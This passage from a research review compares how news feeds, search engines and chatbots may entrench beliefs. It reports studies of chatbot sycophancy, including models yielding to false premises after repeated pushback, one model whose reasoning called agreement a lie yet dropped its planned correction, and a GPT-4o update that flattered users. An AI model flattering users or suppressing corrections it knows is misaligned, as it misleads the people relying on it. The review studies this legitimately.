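Much of the difference between the Facebook and CNN results is probably due to how much political content each treatment added or removed. The average participant in the Facebook control group saw 143 pieces of like-minded content a day, and the average treated participant saw 92. But only about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook was political. If the same share applied to the 51 fewer items, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day. The CNN group, by contrast, watched about 25 hours of political television in a month.

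The studies also differed in what replaced the like-minded content. On Facebook, opposing sources filled less than half of the space that like-minded sources lost, and sources with no clear leaning filled the rest. Most participants therefore got a less partisan feed with only slightly more disagreement. The CNN group got hours of coverage from the other side, although Truth or Fiction notes that the researchers never told them to stop watching Fox.

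The results also depend on who took part. Most people's news diets are mixed or contain little politics, so changing them can't do much on average, but Broockman and Kalla deliberately recruited from the minority with heavy partisan diets. Facebook users with the most like-minded feeds didn't respond more than others, which weakens this explanation. But a feed full of politically similar friends may contain little politics, and is hardly comparable to watching two hours of Fox a day.

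Two experiments published in 2026 complicate the null result from Facebook. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched away from it and the rest kept the feed they already used.

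Switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes, which matches the result of an earlier Meta experiment with chronological feeds. Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

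The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching it off, so their feeds didn't revert. If so, researchers who take an algorithm away from long-standing users could find no effect even if it had changed those users' views years before. However, the evidence for the "on" effect comes from only 1,206 people, who had been using the chronological feed when most X users weren't, so they may not be representative.

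The X result isn't evidence of entrenchment either. An average shift to the right moves conservatives further from the centre but liberals closer to it. Gauthier and colleagues also found no change in affective polarisation, so this looks more like ordinary persuasion by a feed with a conservative slant.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange American users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. They compared five new ranking methods with the platforms' own in a sample of 9,386 people. One new method added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum, and another promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage.

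Across all five methods, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, which is roughly how much it has grown in the United States every two and a half years in recent decades. News knowledge didn't change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the same changes might have a larger effect if the platforms made them.

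Levy found less hostility but no change in opinions, while Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions changed but hostility did not. "Polarisation" is a poor word for both results, because how people feel about the other party is different from what they believe about Ukraine. Beliefs matter more for entrenchment as defined here, and the Facebook experiments provide little sign that news feeds affect them.

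### Years of exposure

Partisan news could still entrench beliefs, because all of these experiments lasted only weeks or months and their participants had already been consuming news for years. Nyhan and colleagues accept that their design can't capture cumulative effects. They add that increasing like-minded content might do more harm than reducing it does good, but they chose to reduce it for ethical reasons.

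Whether this reply succeeds depends on how quickly the effects of news fade. Suppose a one-sided feed moves someone 0.1 points toward her own side each week on a 100-point scale, and a fixed share of the accumulated shift fades each week. The shift stops growing when it reaches 0.1 divided by that share, because the weekly loss then equals the weekly gain. Suppose researchers then cut her exposure by a third for 13 weeks, roughly as in the Facebook experiment.

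| Share that fades each week | Shift built up over years | Change after 13 weeks of reduced exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 0.25 points |
| 1% | 10 points | 0.41 points |

These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. A three-month experiment would produce nearly the same result whether the accumulated effect was large or trivial, and the change would be hard to detect in either case. Slow fading makes the total effect larger and slower to reverse.

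Some evidence points against a large hidden effect. If years on Facebook had gradually entrenched people's beliefs, newer and long-time users might have responded differently to the change, but Nyhan and colleagues found no sign of this. Many of the CNN effects also faded, which suggests that beliefs need continued exposure to last. However, the accounts people followed on X show how an influence can last even if no one remembers a particular post, because it changes what they see next. Neither point settles the question, which would take an experiment that controlled people's news for years.

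Evidence about chatbots will have the same problems. Suppose records show that a chatbot gives liberals and conservatives differently slanted answers, or that people choose chatbots that share their politics. That would show that people were getting slanted information. Many Facebook users were too in 2020, and reducing it left their attitudes about the same. Researchers would still have to measure beliefs before and after. But finding no change after removing personalisation for long-standing chatbot users wouldn't show that it had been harmless, so researchers should also study new users.

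The findings about Google may apply least well to chatbots. Most of the slant came in after the results appeared, when people picked links or went to other sites. A chatbot that gives one synthesised answer removes much of that choice, so what people read depends more on how they word the question and how the chatbot responds to it.

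## How does a chatbot treat a one-sided question differently from a search engine?

Suppose someone asks both Google and a chatbot a one-sided question, "What are the benefits of nuclear energy?"

Google finds pages that match the question, ranks them and lists about ten on the first page. The word "benefits" in a query helps favourable pages rank higher, which can matter a lot. Of the six topics Leung and Urminsky tested, opposite queries left people's beliefs furthest apart on nuclear energy. But the engine can only list pages that already exist, and some will have titles like "Nuclear power: pros and cons". Users see the titles together and choose which to open, so they may notice that the pages disagree even if they read only the ones they like.

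A chatbot works from the question, the earlier conversation and sometimes stored facts about the user. It may search the web and read some pages before it writes a single answer, choosing each word to fit the text so far. The user can then reply. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that this process favours the user's premise, because the text that best fits a loaded question usually accepts its premise. Once accepted, the premise stays in the conversation and affects later answers. Du offers no data, and companies can train a model to question premises, so how often this happens has to be measured.

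A chatbot's format could increase or reduce confirmation of what the user already believes. People can write a whole paragraph to a chatbot, including opinions that a search engine would treat mostly as extra words to match. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier tests in which models agreed more with a belief when the user stated it in the first person, and more when it came in the opening message than in a later objection. A longer prompt can also invite disagreement, as in "I support nuclear power, so what am I missing?", which would be awkward to type into a search engine. It would take a direct comparison to show whether people word prompts more one-sidedly than searches.

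A chatbot gives only one answer, so the user has fewer opportunities for selective exposure. If the chatbot adds a paragraph about waste and building costs, she will probably read it, whereas she could have skipped a link with the same content. If it leaves the paragraph out, she has no list of headlines to alert her to the omission. She may also miss disagreement between sources, since two pages may give very different costs for nuclear power and the answer may contain only one of them. She can then ask a follow-up question that challenges her view, such as what critics would say, or one that supports it, such as whether the waste problem isn't exaggerated.

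### What each system shows for the same question

For many queries, Google now puts an AI Overview, a short synthesised answer with citations, above its usual links. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, collected Google's links, its Overviews and answers from the chatbot Gemini 2.5 Flash for 11,500 queries in December 2025. Overviews appeared for 51.5% of a representative sample of real queries, and more often when people typed a full question. Many people who search for the benefits of nuclear energy will therefore read generated text first, and perhaps nothing else. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked ordinary links about half as often when an Overview appeared, and clicked a source cited in the Overview in only 1% of visits.

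Overviews also take sides on debate questions, such as whether immigration laws need reform. On these questions, 33.4% of Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Taking a side doesn't necessarily confirm the asker's view, since someone hoping for "no" may get a "yes". To find out whether Overviews follow the asker's wording, researchers would have to ask each question both ways round, as Stafford did with Sheffield. Grossman and colleagues tried only cosmetic edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's". They measured how similar two ranked lists of sources were on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the top of the list. Running an identical query twice gave a similarity of 0.86 for ordinary links and 0.69 for Overviews. After a cosmetic edit, these fell to 0.74 and 0.49, so edits that didn't affect the meaning still changed the sources, and changed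 them more for Overviews.

The systems also drew on different pages. On average, 18% of the pages that appeared in either an Overview or the links below it appeared in both. For Overviews and Gemini, both made by Google, the figure was 11%. But ordinary search engines differ just as much. On the 0-to-1 similarity scale, Google's links were less similar to Bing's (0.14) than to the sources in Google's own Overviews (0.23).

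Huang and colleagues studied how systems use the sources they choose. They put 11,000 real search queries to GPT-4o-mini (with and without web search), Perplexity, AI Overviews and ordinary Google. For a subset, they split each summary into factual statements and estimated how well each cited page supported them. In Overviews, pages with a negative tone supported the summary 13.8 percentage points less than average, and social media and forum pages 22.1 points less. A critical page about nuclear power could therefore be cited but contribute little to the answer. But a negative page doesn't necessarily disagree with the user, and some of the little-used pages may have been redundant or poor.

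Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text from GPT-4o-mini without web search, 1.5% with it and 1.0% of the text in Google's AI Overviews. They describe this as reducing hedging by up to 60% while preserving the language of confidence. Their figures don't quite support the claim about confidence, because words such as "always" and "definitely" also fell, from 1.0% to 0.7% with web search and 0.5% in AI Overviews. The balance therefore shifted only somewhat towards certainty. The 60% figure also compares models from two companies, so web search may not be the cause, and neither comparison shows whether the answers were more confident than the pages they cited.

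Both audits measured answers and sources, not what readers believed afterwards. They still complicate any comparison between search and chatbots, because a participant using ordinary Google today may read a synthesised answer unless the researchers remove it.

### Why training can make a chatbot agreeable

Sycophancy comes partly from how companies train chatbots to be helpful. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

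In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that, in existing comparison data, whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred it. They also compared corrections of a user's mistake with well-written answers that confirmed it. People and preference models tended to prefer the corrections, but sometimes chose the sycophantic answers.

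Even a weak preference can have a large effect. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are more common among a model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose a model would agree with a mistaken user in 30 of 100 answers, but in 6 of the 10 highest-scoring ones. Training that favours those ten pushes the rate of agreement from 30% towards 60%.

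Newer evidence suggests that people's preference for agreeable answers is weak, and not always bad. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded how agreeable the answers were in three large sets of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. In all three, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, in which case agreeing is correct.

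The exception was Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote for the answer they prefer. When users there made moral or interpersonal claims that the grading model judged invalid, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In the third dataset, whose annotators were sampled from five countries to capture diverse values, the gap was −2.3 points. Whose approval a company uses, and how it collects that approval, therefore matters a good deal.

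OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The new version, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

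OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, it calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. Still, in this case the approval data favored a model that didn't serve users' interests.

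### How often current models agree

Counting the arguments a chatbot offers on each side is one way to measure agreement after a single message. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this for 30 decisions, such as how much money to send a stranger. In their main experiment, 62% of the points the chatbot raised favoured what the user was already leaning towards. They also wrote two standard opening messages for each decision, one leaning each way. In its first reply, the chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. The same arguments were available in both cases, so a stronger case on one side can't explain the difference.

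They then sent the 60 messages to 102 other models, including ones in leading consumer products as of September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing points on average, and there was no upward trend after 2024. This tilt looks like a stable feature of chatbots, but it seems fairly mild because more than a third of the main chatbot's points went against the user. The messages also stated a leaning outright, while a one-sided question, such as one about the benefits of nuclear energy, only hints at one.

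Chatbots do worse when someone argues with them. In tests reported in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4 to 11% of their answers, and asserting something false made them change 15 to 34%. Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, but *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that some earlier tests didn't include a comparison without pressure.

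The hardest test of repeated pressure is in *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A language model played a confident, mistaken user who never gave in and made a new argument each turn, starting with a question that contained either a false factual premise or a stereotype. The table gives the share of 100 conversations in which the chatbot ended up asserting the false premise or the stereotype as a general truth.

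| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-premise figures include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the chatbot didn't give the correct answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, including its own, although its verdicts matched a human's 88% of the time.

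In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal and repeated this for eleven turns, then agreed with the user. In its written reasoning at that point, DeepSeek described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of the reply. When DeepSeek or Gemini accepted a false premise, the correct answer was still in the reasoning 83% of the time, so the user was missing information that the chatbot had already produced.

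Most people would probably encounter much lower failure rates. Few users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, and Jain and colleagues note that conversations in WildChat, a widely used collection of real chats, average only 2.5 turns per user. The simulated user was also unusually skilled. DeepSeek failed within five turns 20% of the time against fixed scripts and 50% of the time against the adaptive user. But the people most attached to a belief are presumably the most likely to keep arguing, so the average conversation may not represent the ones in which beliefs become entrenched.

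Which company's model does best depends on the test. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scored answers to dementia-care questions out of 7 as the prompts applied more social pressure. GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6 and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. Those results roughly fit the table, but *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found nearly the reverse. Under the most effective form of pressure, GPT-5.4-Mini's reasoning was sycophantic 79% of the time and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's 31%.

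Companies' own sycophancy scores can measure different behavior. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in the company's sycophancy audit, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Anthropic was counting unprompted excess in praise, agreement or apology, so we can't infer from a good score how the model would respond after twenty objections. Rates may also have improved since Tang and colleagues ran their tests. TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) relays a statement from the University of Cincinnati, where one of the researchers works, that companies have since made substantial changes.

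### Memory and personalisation

Google seems to tailor its results to people's politics very little, judging by the small partisan gap that Robertson and colleagues found. Grossman and colleagues provide more recent but more limited evidence. They ran 100 queries from one author's signed-in Chrome profile and compared the links with those from an anonymous automated search. The similarity was 0.79, almost the same as between two automated searches (0.81). Changing the city from Newark to Austin lowered similarity by 0.02. A test of one person's profile can't rule out personalisation for others, and most of the 100 queries weren't political.

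Chatbots have more personal material to use than search engines do, and are often designed to use it. Many can build a profile of the user from past conversations and add it to the model's input before each new question. Others include the earlier conversation itself, which can now run to hundreds of thousands of words. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it memory-induced sycophancy when stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that should be neutral. For example, a chatbot that has stored "campaigns for nuclear power" might play down the cost of new reactors.

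To test how real chat histories affect advice, Jain and colleagues had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models either a student's conversation or a memory profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on personal dilemmas. They measured how often the advice failed to say that the user had done anything wrong. Memory profiles increased this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but didn't change it significantly for GPT 5.1.

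Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller but broader effect with invented users. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. This suggests some of the effect comes from the social tone of a personal conversation, whoever the person is. By contrast, two of the models Jain and colleagues tested became more agreeable even after an artificial conversation unrelated to the user. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase.

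Jain and colleagues tested political explanations rather than advice about quarrels. They asked two models to explain political topics, with and without each student's chat history, and had the students rate how far the explanations reflected their own views. The history made a difference only when the model could infer the student's politics, which GPT 4.1 Mini did at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. In those cases, students rated the explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale than when the model couldn't infer their politics. Someone could therefore ask a balanced question about nuclear energy and still get an answer framed to match her views because of her earlier chats.

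Memory can also preserve a correction. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memory systems using earlier conversations in which a user had said something mistaken. With one system, Zep, later answers to moral questions were sycophantic 24.8% of the time if the chatbot had originally supported the mistake and 15.7% if it had pushed back. On science questions, the rates were 8.5% and 3.6%. When the user had also admitted the error, sycophancy dropped sharply in every system tested.

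## In direct comparisons, do chatbot users end up more entrenched than search users?

Researchers who randomly assigned people to a chatbot or a search engine have so far found no sign that chatbot users' opinions move further towards the side they started on than search users' opinions do. But few of them measured this, and most who did had samples too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers did find differences earlier in the process, in how people word their questions and how much they check the answers.

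### Two tools, one set of documents

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to answering the question. The researchers asked 115 Americans for their views on one of three topics: universal health care, the cancellation of student debt, or federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities. Participants answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option, so everyone had to take a side. The researchers then randomly assigned 40 people to a search engine and 75 to a chatbot built on GPT-4. About half of the chatbot users had a version that cited its sources. Everyone made at least three queries, wrote a short essay and rated their attitude again.

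Both tools drew on the same 47 documents for each topic (18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral), and the chatbot had instructions to stay neutral. This removes most of the usual difference in what the two tools offer. Some may remain, because the search engine looked for words that sounded like those in the query while the chatbot matched documents by meaning, so the same query could bring up different documents.

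Finally, everyone read two new articles, one on each side, and rated each from 1 to 5. The last three rows of the table show the rating of the article that matched the reader's view minus the rating of the one that opposed it.

| | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with sources | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query balance | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 0.01 |
| Attitude change towards own side | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.60 |
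| Essay sentences for own side minus sentences against | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% | 0.998 |
| Agreement with the article | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 | 0.002 |
| Trust in the article | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| How extreme the article seemed | −0.53 | −1.11 | −1.08 | 0.21 |

Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than search users, and it made no difference whether the chatbot cited sources. The percentages make this gap look larger than it is. Chatbot users made about 3.5 queries each, so a 15% balance toward confirming queries amounts to one extra confirming query for every two people. Search users made about one extra for every twenty people.

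Most queries took no side. Sharma and colleagues report that 20.2% of queries favoured the participant's own view and 5.2% the opposite view. They present these as averages for all participants, but the figures probably describe only the group that used the chatbot without sources. The gap between the two figures is 15 percentage points, which exactly matches the gap for that group, while the average gap across all three groups would be only 10.7 points.

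The researchers suggest that people were more opinionated with the chatbot because they wrote to it as they would to a person. For instance, one participant complained about greedy colleges before asking whether the debate about debt forgiveness was missing the real issue. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

The more one-sided questions had no visible effect on attitudes or essays. But chatbot users preferred the article that agreed with them about twice as strongly as search users did, which Sharma and colleagues count as polarisation.

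We can't tell from the article ratings whether the chatbot widened the gap or the search engine narrowed it, because people rated the articles only once and every group looked something up. Search users had just opened an average of 3.3 articles that disagreed with them, which may have made them more patient with the next one, while chatbot users had mostly read summaries. But the article ratings may also have picked up a change that the attitude scale missed, since it had only six points and was fairly coarse. If so, the chatbot increased biased assimilation without yet changing anyone's opinion.

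The chatbot didn't eliminate selective reading either. About 58% of the articles that search users opened agreed with them, and chatbot users spent about 60% of their reading time on answers that agreed with them (117 seconds, compared with 79 on answers that disagreed). These measures aren't equivalent, though, because someone who asks a chatbot for arguments on her own side gets more agreeing text to read, so the reading times partly reflect the questions.

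### When the chatbot took a side

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues built chatbots with opinions. A slanted chatbot retrieved only the neutral documents and those on one side, and its instructions told it to lean the same way. The researchers randomly assigned 148 new people to a chatbot that shared their view or one that opposed it, and reused the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment as the neutral group. (Their introduction gives a total of 213 people, but the groups add up to 223.)

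| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query balance | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Attitude change towards own side | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own side minus sentences against | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Agreement with the article | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Trust in the article | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| How extreme the article seemed | −1.63 | −1.09 | −1.03 |

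The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled the balance of confirming queries. In a conversation, each answer affects what the user asks next, so a slanted answer can lead to a more slanted question. A slanted search engine might have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't include one.

Attitudes also moved 0.27 points towards people's own side, equivalent to about one person in four moving one step on the six-point scale. Compared with the neutral chatbot, only the differences in queries and agreement were significant at the 5% level. Attitude change just missed that level (p = 0.053), and the other three measures had p-values of about 0.09, so Sharma and colleagues overstate their results when they write that polarisation was significantly higher on every measure. They also report the difference in essays as 0.7 standard deviations, but it is about 0.37 when calculated from their averages.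 Still, all six measures differed in the same direction, so the agreeing chatbot probably had some effect.

People rated the biased chatbot that agreed with them about as neutral as the one that really was neutral, but they noticed the bias when the chatbot opposed them. This is a reason to doubt that users would correct for sycophancy on their own.

The opposing chatbot barely affected people's queries or attitudes. It made their essays more balanced, but people could have been repeating what they had just read without believing it.

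### Narrow questions and one-sided questions

Other comparisons also find that people ask chatbots narrower questions, but a narrow question isn't always one-sided. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with ChatGPT or Google for eight days and keep a diary. Google users added a code to each search to hide AI Overviews. ChatGPT users described starting with a narrow question in 32 of 98 diary entries, while Google users did so in 5 of 140.

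Most of these narrow questions were personal. One participant gave ChatGPT their height, weight and activity level and asked how much protein, fat and carbohydrate to eat. That question doesn't presume an answer, and may well be better than a general one. But personalisation could also narrow the answer to a broad question. Another participant asked about nutrients in general and got a personal plan, because ChatGPT had saved information from the day before.

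The difference in narrow questions is large but comes from few people. Only 14 of the 40 ChatGPT users and 21 of the 40 Google users finished the study, and each wrote several of the entries. The people who kept using ChatGPT for eight days may also have been unusual.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a similar narrowing among people looking for live events. Chat users searched fewer of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre) and more often asked for events that weren't in the catalogue. The paper calls this an echo chamber, because people search for what they assume is available and the results reflect that assumption. But someone who asks only about concerts isn't defending a belief about them. As with the positive test strategy, people can search narrowly without wanting a particular answer.

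A small interview study provides the best evidence that the person matters more than the tool. For *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults in 2023 as they researched two science-related dilemmas using both Google and Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search. Sixteen of them showed confirmation bias on Google, and the same sixteen showed it on Bing Chat. One man, who believed people should only use reusable utensils, searched Google for "bamboo utensils disadvantages" and then asked the chatbot the same thing.

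However, participants researched the same topic with both tools, one right after the other. The participant who had already looked for the disadvantages of bamboo with one tool had an obvious next question for the other. The researchers also recorded whether each person showed the bias but not how often, so their result is compatible with that of Sharma and colleagues, whose chatbot users asked somewhat more confirming questions on average.

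### What came back from a leading question

Sharma and colleagues gave their first chatbot balanced documents and told it to be neutral. An ordinary chatbot may follow the slant of a question more closely, as Google does. Leung and Urminsky found that opposite Google queries moved beliefs in opposite directions. They ran a similar test with ChatGPT 3.5, in which 774 people saw a ready-made answer to one of eight one-sided queries (two on each of four topics) and then reported their beliefs.

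The answers acknowledged the other side. The one on caffeine's benefits, for instance, included a warning that too much can cause insomnia, stomach upset and tremors. Beliefs still differed in the direction of the query on all four topics, so the caveats at the end evidently didn't cancel out the rest of the answers. The gap in beliefs between opposite queries was 0.53 standard deviations for both gas prices and crime rates, and 0.50 for nuclear energy.

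The corresponding Google effects were 0.54, 0.29 and 1.39. ChatGPT's effect was smaller for nuclear energy and larger for crime, but these experiments can't establish which tool misleads people more on either topic, because Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to queries, not to tools, and the two sets of experiments used different participants. Google users also ran a live search, while the ChatGPT group read one prepared text. A different answer from the same model might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

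The published caffeine effect for ChatGPT is 0.1, with a p-value below 0.001. These can't both be right. Eight groups of roughly equal size would have about 97 people each, so an effect of 0.1 gives a t statistic of

t ≈ 0.1 × √(97 / 2) ≈ 0.7

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.5. To get below 0.001, the effect would have to be nearly 0.5. The decimal point may be in the wrong place, since 1.0 would be close to the Google effect of 1.08, but that's a guess.

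Chatbots can also make a leading question more neutral before answering it. When Leung and Urminsky typed "nuclear energy is good" into the AI version of Bing, it searched for "nuclear energy pros and cons" instead, and it changed "gas prices will go up" to "gas prices prediction". It didn't do this consistently, and in a study of 296 people using the tool, opposite queries about caffeine still led to different beliefs.

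These experiments show that a chatbot's answer to a leading question can persuade people. But the researchers assigned the questions regardless of what people already believed, so the results aren't evidence of entrenchment. For example, someone who thinks caffeine is harmful may well moderate her view after reading about its benefits.

### Checking the answer, and learning from it

Chatbot users seem to do less checking. In Mittal and colleagues' nutrition study, Google users described comparing what they found with another source in 27 of 140 diary entries, while ChatGPT users described this in 3 of 98. Google users mentioned judging a source's credibility in 43 entries, and ChatGPT users mentioned it in none.

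Dabran-Zivan and colleagues found a subtler difference. On Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources, and 23 opened official ones such as the health ministry's website. On Bing Chat, half of them clicked the cited sources, but mainly to check whether the chatbot had summarised them correctly. That can expose an invented claim but not the omission of sources that disagreed. None asked the chatbot what other experts thought or why it had chosen those sources. Twelve said they trusted it because they thought machines were more objective than people.

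People who check a chatbot's answers less could become more entrenched if it agrees with them. But people who trust a chatbot too readily may also accept answers they don't like, which is the opposite of motivated reasoning. The outcome depends largely on what the chatbot tells them.

A series of experiments by Shiri Melumad and a colleague, Yun, with 10,462 people in total, also provides evidence that people learn less deeply from chatbots than from search engines. In the first, described in PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 1,104 people used Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden and then wrote advice for a friend. Across the series, chatbot users had shallower knowledge, put less into their advice, and wrote advice that other people were less likely to follow. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower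 knowledge than using Google search*, presents this as a drawback of learning that feels effortless.

In Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, she explains that search users have to work out for themselves how information from different sources fits together. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist quoted in the same article, thinks people could recover some of the benefit by following the chatbot's links or checking its facts, but the diaries and interviews suggest that many don't.

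The evidence from smaller studies is weaker. In the nutrition study, ChatGPT users scored 11.6 on the final test and Google users scored 12.9. Mittal and colleagues describe this as a worse outcome for ChatGPT users, but their p-value of 0.069 is one-sided, meaning it covers only differences in the expected direction. The two-sided value is about 0.14, so with 35 people the difference could easily be chance. On one question, comparing animal and plant protein, only 21% of ChatGPT users answered correctly, compared with 57% of Google users. Participants also noticed that ChatGPT suggested meat by default, so its answers may have left out information that they didn't know to ask for.

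It isn't clear what shallow learning would do to an existing belief. Someone who knows little about the opposing case may dismiss it more easily, but a belief that rests on little knowledge may also be easier to change. The participants in Melumad and Yun's gardening study had no position to defend, so the results don't help decide between these possibilities.

Many people now have both tools on one page, because search engines put AI summaries above their links. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 American adults on four disputed health topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. For each topic, the researchers wrote twelve mock search results, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. They found that AI summaries influenced people's attitudes. So even if chatbots entrench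 beliefs more than plain links do, today's search engines might also contribute to the problem.

### What people believed afterwards

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and its collaborators, is the largest comparison. The study randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale, researched two of the four topics, then rated all the statements again. The two topics they didn't research served as a baseline.

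Researching a topic increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, about equally with a chatbot or a search engine. In the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of search added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished slightly faster, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search users.

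This is good evidence against a large difference in learning, but it doesn't show that the tools are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be too small to matter. They treat the fact that their interval "fully encloses" this zone as support for equivalence, but to show that a difference is negligible, the whole interval has to fit inside the zone. The gain in knowledge from chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third smaller to about half larger than the gain from search.

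Measuring knowledge also doesn't show whether people became more entrenched. Luettgau and colleagues did measure political opinions, and people who researched a topic moved towards progressive positions by about the same amount with either tool. But they averaged over all participants, which could hide opposite shifts among progressives and conservatives, just as averaging would have hidden the opposite shifts in the 1979 death penalty experiment.

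Their measure of "extremism" recorded whether a person's answer crossed 3.5 on the seven-point scale, meaning the person changed sides, so it doesn't fill this gap. Someone who went from 5 to 7 would count as unchanged, although that is entrenchment, while someone who went from 4, the actual midpoint, to 3 would count as having changed.

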